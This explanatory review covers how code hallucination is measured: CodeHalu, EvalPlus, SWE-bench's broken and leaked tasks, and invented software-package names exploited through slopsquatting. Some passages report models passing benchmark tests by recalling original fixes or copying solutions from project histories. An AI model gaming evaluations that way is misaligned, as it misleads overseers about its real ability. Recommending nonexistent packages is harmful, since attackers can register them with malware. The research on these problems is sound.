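Pass@1 is the relevant number for someone who receives a single answer. A high pass@5 helps only if something can pick out the correct program, and Chen and colleagues compare this to having an "oracle" that knows the tests. Their model solved three example problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On average, a single attempt at these problems succeeds 36% of the time, while pass@100 is about 80%. However, a single attempt at the hardest problem fails 99.5% of the time.

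### Why similar code can be wrong

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, adapted the BLEU score for this purpose:

**CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match**

The four weights add up to 1. Weighted BLEU gives more importance to the programming language's keywords, syntax match compares the programs' grammatical structure, and data-flow match compares how values pass between variables. CodeBLEU agreed with programmers' ratings better than BLEU or exact matching did, but it still measures resemblance to one solution.

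A tiny difference in the text can decide whether a program works. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that one of HumanEval's own reference solutions, a function that checks dates, rejected 31 December as invalid because it lacked a pair of brackets. Two correct programs can also share very little text if they solve the problem in different ways.

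Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably on four randomly chosen problems. A higher similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a mitigation method has made code more correct. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses CodeBLEU only to monitor training, not to choose between models.

### How CodeHalu finds hallucinations

Failed tests can also serve as a measure of hallucination. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, define a code hallucination as code that looks correct, or at least has valid syntax, but does not run as expected or does not meet the requirements. They identified common kinds in four steps:

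1. Seventeen models wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with tests.
2. The CodeHalu algorithm recorded any program that consisted of gibberish or endless repetition.
3. It ran the other programs on every test and recorded each crash or wrong result.
4. It merged identical failures and counted them. A failure that often appeared across several models counted as a common hallucination.

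The researchers sorted the resulting 18 kinds of failure into four categories with two subtypes each. They then built a benchmark, CodeHaluEval, with 8,883 samples from 699 tasks. Its **hallucination rate** is the number of hallucinated samples divided by the total number of samples. The table shows the rate for three of the 17 models.

| Category | What goes wrong | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemma-7B |
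|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Operations on the wrong type of data, or access to a list position that does not exist | 19.2% | 33.1% | 46.9% |
| Naming | Undefined variables, or modules that do not exist | 20.0% | 6.7% | 37.0% |
| Resource | Too much memory, numerical overflow or badly controlled loops | 2.2% | 27.9% | 14.5% |
| Logic | Wrong results, repetition or gibberish | 58.2% | 67.7% | 98.1% |
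| All samples | | 33.0% | 41.0% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate and Gemma-7B the highest. The paper's text gives a range of about 20% to 60%, but no model in its results table is below 33%.

Tian and colleagues kept only tasks on which a particular kind of failure was frequent, so the benchmark contains mostly problems that these models found difficult. Its rates, including GPT-4's one third, therefore don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The selection of tasks also explains why every model gave wrong results on at least 78% of the samples for that subtype.

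The overall rate also depends on the mix of samples. The figures imply that about 71% of GPT-4's hallucinations were programs that ran but produced the wrong result. Importing a nonexistent module, which many people would consider the clearest case of hallucination, was rare. Ten of the 17 models never did it, perhaps because such exercises seldom need outside software. Claude 3 Haiku had a higher overall rate than GPT-4 but made far fewer naming errors, so a user worried about invented names would prefer it.

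### Hallucination or ordinary bug?

Under CodeHalu's definition, nearly every failed program is a hallucination. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate hallucinations from ordinary errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is based on. A wrong boundary in a sorting program is an ordinary error, because the sorting method is real and the debugger only has to correct the boundary. Code built on a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because debugging cannot make the module exist.

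The table applies both definitions to four programs.

| Program | CodeHalu | *Refusing the Impossible* |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts wrongly because a boundary is off by one | Hallucination | Error |
| Uses a variable that it never defined | Hallucination | Probably an error |
| Imports a module that does not exist | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Passes the tests but falsely claims to use a fixed amount of memory | Sound | Hallucination |

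Dasu and colleagues classify hallucinations by the kind of truth they violate, how they appear in the code, and how the model behaves. The truth may be permanent, such as a mathematical theorem, or one that could change. The model may, for example, present invented code with full confidence, or warn that the request may be impossible and write the code anyway.

Seventeen open-weight models received 270 requests that no program could satisfy, such as keeping an exact count of the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The models wrote baseless code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. They also received 91 nearly identical requests that were possible and refused only once in 1,547 responses, so the refusals did not come from general caution. On theoretically impossible requests, the hallucination rate was 84% for the smallest models and 32% for the largest.

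In 43% of the hallucinations, the code compiled and ran, and only the comments or explanation contained a false claim. Tests alone would miss these errors. Dasu and colleagues relied on an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human labels on 130 of 138 responses.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) limits the term "hallucination" to code that relies on fabricated or unsupported elements, while *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a scheme that also includes insecure and poorly structured code. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition counts even an ordinary bug, because it breaks a hard constraint.

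The definition of hallucination affects which mitigation methods look useful. Giving a model access to software documentation could prevent most invented modules without fixing faulty logic. This would hardly change CodeHalu's overall rate but could greatly reduce hallucinations as Dasu and colleagues define them.

### Tests that accept wrong code

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a function written by ChatGPT that was meant to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted the elements but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not keep the order. The function still passed HumanEval's tests.

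Their system, EvalPlus, generates more tests. ChatGPT writes about 30 inputs for each problem, and a program makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus compares the generated code's output with a reference solution's. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by Liu and colleagues' count, to 764.1.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
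|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

With stronger tests, GPT-4's failure rate rose from 11.6% to 23.8% on the same programs. Phind-CodeLlama, which had scored below ChatGPT, moved ahead of it, so weak tests can also reverse a comparison between a mitigation method and its baseline.

The quality of the tests matters more than their number. A selection averaging 16.1 tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as much as the full set did. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions and had to correct them before using the solutions to judge other code.

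A program can pass every test without doing what was requested. For example, if a function should recognise prime numbers and the tests use only 2, 7 and 9, a program that returns "yes" for 2 and 7 and "no" for everything else passes.

### Sampling until something passes

Chen and colleagues' best model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one program each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers used the grading tests to choose one, it solved 77.5%. The gain of about 40 points came from access to those tests and doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code. When the researchers instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%.

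Filtering is a reasonable mitigation if the user has tests, as many programmers do. But researchers then need separate tests to score the result, because filtering makes weak tests more misleading. Suppose each program a model writes has a 20% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. With one program per problem, the reported score is 25%, and 5% of the problems get a wrong program that passes. With 20 programs per problem and a random choice among those that pass, the reported score is 99.7%, but about 20% of the problems get a wrong program that passes.

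### Tests that reject correct code, and leaked problems

Newer benchmarks use real software projects. In SWE-bench, a model receives a report of a problem in an open-source Python project and must change the project's code to fix it. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and they sometimes check details that are missing from the report.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed, from a 500-task version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description did not give that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

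*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of such hidden requirements on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts whose tests did not. Removing the affected tests did not change the overall ranking of the models much, but those tests favoured models that reproduced the names the original developers had chosen.

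A model that saw the original fix during training has an advantage on these tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about the SWE-bench tasks. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had a setting called "edit_only", which the tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for.

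OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that passes 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some were easy to pass because their tests checked too little, which was the main fault in 4% to 9% of all tasks. In others, models probably guessed or remembered details missing from the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

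A mitigation method that trains a model further on public code could raise its score through the same kind of leak. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish checks for leaks, a list of hidden requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### Beyond correctness

Good code is also easy to read and maintain, and fits the rest of the project. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores these qualities with criteria written by the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide what goes into the code. A program that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other programs get a weighted score, much as NAVSIM treats hard and soft constraints in driving. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* similarly combines tests with measures of how well the code follows the project's conventions. Both companies designed their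 own criteria, and Cognition also sells a coding agent.

Relevance has no common metric. SWE-bench checks that a change does not break existing features, but a model can add unrequested features without losing points. The closest measure is one of Dasu and colleagues' behaviour labels, for models that solve a different task or drop a requirement without saying so.

The simplest test of plausibility is whether the code has valid syntax, but this test hardly distinguishes between models any more. Even in 2024, Tian and colleagues found an average syntax error rate of only 0.002. CodeBLEU also measures plausibility more than correctness, as ROUGE does for answers.

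Plausible errors are the most useful for testing detectors. *Delulu* (2026) uses invented functions and libraries whose names follow the conventions of the surrounding code, so a detector cannot rely on odd names. It runs the code to confirm each label. It leaves out logic errors, so a model that passes may still write faulty programs. Tests label whole programs rather than individual lines. For *CoHalLo* (2025), a study of detectors that find the faulty line, 20 annotators checked 15,000 programs by hand and marked hallucinated lines in 6,683.

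### Where the leading models stand

Short exercises no longer distinguish the best models. On SvelteBench, a small test of web programming, 31 models have a pass@1 of 100%.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 larger tasks from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Before release, Pigott checked that each reference solution scored 100% and the unchanged project scored zero. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private to limit leaks.

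The table compares three models on this and other current benchmarks. The software index comes from the research group Epoch AI, as reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The coding agent index comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 67.3% | 63.7% | 46.5% |
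| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | – |
| Epoch AI software index | – | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis coding agent index | – | 67 | 70 |
| SvelteBench | 93.3% | 100% | – |

Model rankings depend on the benchmark. Fable 5.1 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both indexes but 17 points behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Opus 5.5 leads ExpertCrowd-SWE by a margin that is not statistically significant, but is behind dozens of models on SvelteBench.

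Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks the model completed. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores understate how well these models handle everyday programming.

The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out too late for these comparisons. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

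## Code generation: invented software packages

Unlike CodeHalu's short exercises, larger programs usually rely on *packages*, bundles of code that other programmers have published for reuse. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, using commands such as "pip install numpy". JavaScript programmers use a registry called npm.

A language model can produce a plausible package name that nobody has registered. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was given a prompt for Python packages that work with a European weather centre's tools. It listed both real packages, such as "cffi", and invented ones, such as "pyeawr". An attacker can register an invented name and attach malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who installs the package the model suggested.

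Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens:

**package hallucination rate = recommended names that are not in the registry / all recommended names**

### How the study counted invented names

The study tested three GPT models and 13 open models. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Llama-2 wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 pieces of code.

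Code does not always show which packages it needs. For example, the Python line "import yaml" loads a module called "yaml", but the package that contains it is called PyYAML. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways:

1. They searched the code for install commands.
2. They gave each program back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it needed.
3. They showed the model the original request again and asked which packages would be useful.

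They then compared every name with the full PyPI and npm package lists from 10 January 2024. Of the 2.23 million recommended names, 19.7% were not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open models. The table shows five of the 16 models.

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek 1B | 13.6% | 27.5% |
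| WizardCoder 33B | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |

Nearly all the package names came from the two direct questions. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python names were in install commands, so the overall rate mostly describes lists that the models wrote on request. The rate for install commands alone can be much lower. DeepSeek 6.7B invented 16.6% of all its Python names but 10.5% of those in install commands.

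### What a registry lookup can and cannot settle

Checking for invented packages is an unusually clean measure of compliance because a program can look up each name without an AI judge, a reference answer or a set of tests.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forces the rate of invented package names to zero by watching for install commands and blocking any token that cannot lead to a name on an approved list. It added at most 0.3 seconds per response and did not lower scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. But a zero rate shows only that the names exist. For example, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, may begin to write "google-protobuf", which is not on PyPI, instead of the real package name, "protobuf". Once the model has written "google-", the method can only steer it to a registered name that starts that way, whether or not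 that package is useful.

The registry can also contain the wrong package under a plausible name. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The PDF tool is "tabula-py". Because "tabula" exists, the package hallucination rate counts it as correct.

A registry lookup can miss an invented package name if someone later publishes a package under it. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package, "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and people downloaded it 30,000 times in three months. From then on, a lookup would have counted the same bad advice as correct. Deleted packages cause the opposite error,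 because a lookup counts their names as invented, but Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the Python names counted as invented had belonged to packages since removed from PyPI.

Some correct names never appear on a public registry, such as those of a company's private packages and of modules that come with Python, like "math" and "json". Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting Python's built-in modules as invented raised the measured hallucination rates for Python by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points. It also exaggerated the benefit of giving the model a list of relevant packages. This method appeared to lower the rate by 18.0 points (from 32.3% to 14.3%), but the reduction was 13.2 points (from 24.7% to 11.5%) once the error was corrected.

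In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), more careful checking reduced the number of package names counted as invented by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. The first versions of the paper used package lists from 2025. The fourth, from November 2026, checked each name twice against the live registries and compared the package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. Most of the 296 removed names came from correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name, and 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.

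Twenty-five of the 2,282 distinct package names that the models invented in April had been registered by November, at least one of them with malware. Anyone who looked up the names in November without checking when they were registered would have counted those 25 as correct.

### Rate per package and rate per answer

Suppose two models each recommend 30 packages across ten answers. Model A names two real packages in each of nine answers, then lists 12 in the tenth, six of them invented. Model B names three packages in every answer, and three of its answers contain one invented name each.

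| | Invented names / all names | Answers with an invented name | Average of the ten answers' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6/30 = 20% | 1/10 = 10% | 5% |
| Model B | 3/30 = 10% | 3/10 = 30% | 10% |

Model A invents a larger share of the packages it names, but its users are less likely to receive an answer with an invented name. The last column, which Djire and colleagues also report, weights every answer equally, so one long list of packages cannot dominate it.

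Refusals can cause a similar reversal. Churilov tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on the prompts used by Spracklen and colleagues. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Invented names / all names | Answers with an invented name | Refused or gave no code | Answers with an invented name, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
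| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst hallucination rate per package but the best per answer, mainly because it gave no code for almost a third of the prompts. When those prompts are excluded, it ranks third per answer.

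### Fewer invented names, worse programs

Spracklen and colleagues tested three mitigation methods on two of the open models:

- **Retrieval:** The system searches a database of statements about what 20,000 popular packages can do, and adds the five most relevant to the prompt.
- **Self-refinement:** The model checks whether each package it named is valid. If it decides that one is not, it answers again without that package, up to five times.
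- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers removed the invented names from the models' earlier answers and trained the models further on what was left.

The table shows the package hallucination rate next to pass@1 on HumanEval, the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B, invented names | DeepSeek 6.7B, pass@1 | CodeLlama 7B, invented names | CodeLlama 7B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
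| None | 16.1% | 51.4% | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | – | 13.4% | – |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | – | 25.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 25.3% | 10.3% | 16.4% |
| All three | 2.4% | – | 9.3% | – |

Fine-tuning removed 83% of DeepSeek's invented names, but the model then solved only half as many programming problems. Judged by the package hallucination rate alone, fine-tuning would be the best single method. CodeLlama's programming performance fell less, but it solved fewer problems to begin with. The paper's abstract says that the methods reduced invented names "while maintaining code quality", which is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek result.

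The training answers were lists of packages, not programs, which may explain the loss, but the study did not test this. It also did not measure code quality for the other methods. Retrieval and self-refinement leave the model unchanged, so they should harm code quality less, but they can still lead it to choose a less suitable package. HumanEval would probably not detect this, because its short problems rarely need outside packages. The retrieval result may also overstate the method's benefit, since many of the prompts came from descriptions of popular packages that were probably in the database.

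Later work suggests that the loss is avoidable. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make real package names more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of its output close to the original model's. This reduced the package hallucination rate by 88% and preserved scores on standard coding benchmarks. They recommend reporting the hallucination rate, the change in the model's other output and its coding ability together, because methods that do well on one often do badly on another.

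A method can also lower the rate of invented packages by recommending fewer packages. Djire and colleagues tested nudging, in which a second model replaces tokens that the first predicts with low confidence. Across eight small models, nudging lowered the rate for Python from 24.7% to 21.3%, but the number of recommended packages fell from 79,965 to 17,628.

To detect such losses, they propose a *package utility* score, which serves much the same purpose as reporting recall beside CHAIR. For each prompt, they compile a set of real packages whose descriptions fit the task. Precision is the share of recommended names in this set, recall is the share of the set that the model names, and the score is their F1. An answer with no packages scores zero.

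The score is rough because a programmer usually needs only one of several similar packages. When the set grew from one package to ten, average recall fell from 23.4% to 2.7%. Always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding) had the highest utility however the set was built, and it lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 25.6%. The utility ranking leaves out retrieval, which had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 18.1%, but made JavaScript results worse for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 points on average across all eight.

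### Can models recognise invented names?

Spracklen and colleagues also tested four models as detectors. They asked each model whether a name was a valid Python package, using real and invented names from its own answers and other models' answers.

| Model | Own names, precision | Own names, recall | Other models' names, precision | Other models' names, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
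| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Three of the four models detected their own invented package names fairly well, so a model can recommend a package that it would classify as invalid if asked. CodeLlama classified most names as valid, which explains why self-refinement hardly helped it.

Invented names are probably rarer in normal use than in the test, which would lower precision. If DeepSeek correctly judged 80% of real names and 80% of invented names, and 16 of every 100 names were invented, more than half of the names it flagged as invented would be real. A registry lookup takes less compute and is more accurate, except when someone has already registered the invented name.

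Checking whether repeated answers agree would miss many invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the names appeared in all ten repeats, and 39% appeared in none.

### Newer models and coding agents

Churilov concludes that the models from 2025 and 2026 are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the test, had a rate of 4.8%, compared with an average of 21.7% for the earlier open models. But Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, while the original study mostly asked models for lists, so the two sets of rates are only roughly comparable. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. None of the five models tested is among the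 strongest available in December 2026.

The rate also depends heavily on what users ask. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open models for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist, and 16 of them treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. In Djire and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B's rates were 7.6% to 24.9% on ordinary prompts, depending on the programming language, and 46.6% to 76.6% when the prompt named an invented package. Such prompts measure whether a model challenges a user's mistake, which ordinary prompts rarely test.

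TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes a test of 100 tasks in which coding agents that reasoned step by step and searched the web before recommending packages hallucinated about half as often as models working alone. On some complex tasks, the agents still invented one or two package names, compared with two to four for the models alone.

An agent that runs its own install commands gets an error message when a package does not exist, and can then choose another. The finished program may therefore contain no invented names even if the agent tried several. If an attacker had registered one of them, the malicious code would already have run. A useful rate for agents would be based on every package the agent tried to install. Churilov's study did not cover agents, and TrendAI's test is too small to give a precise rate.
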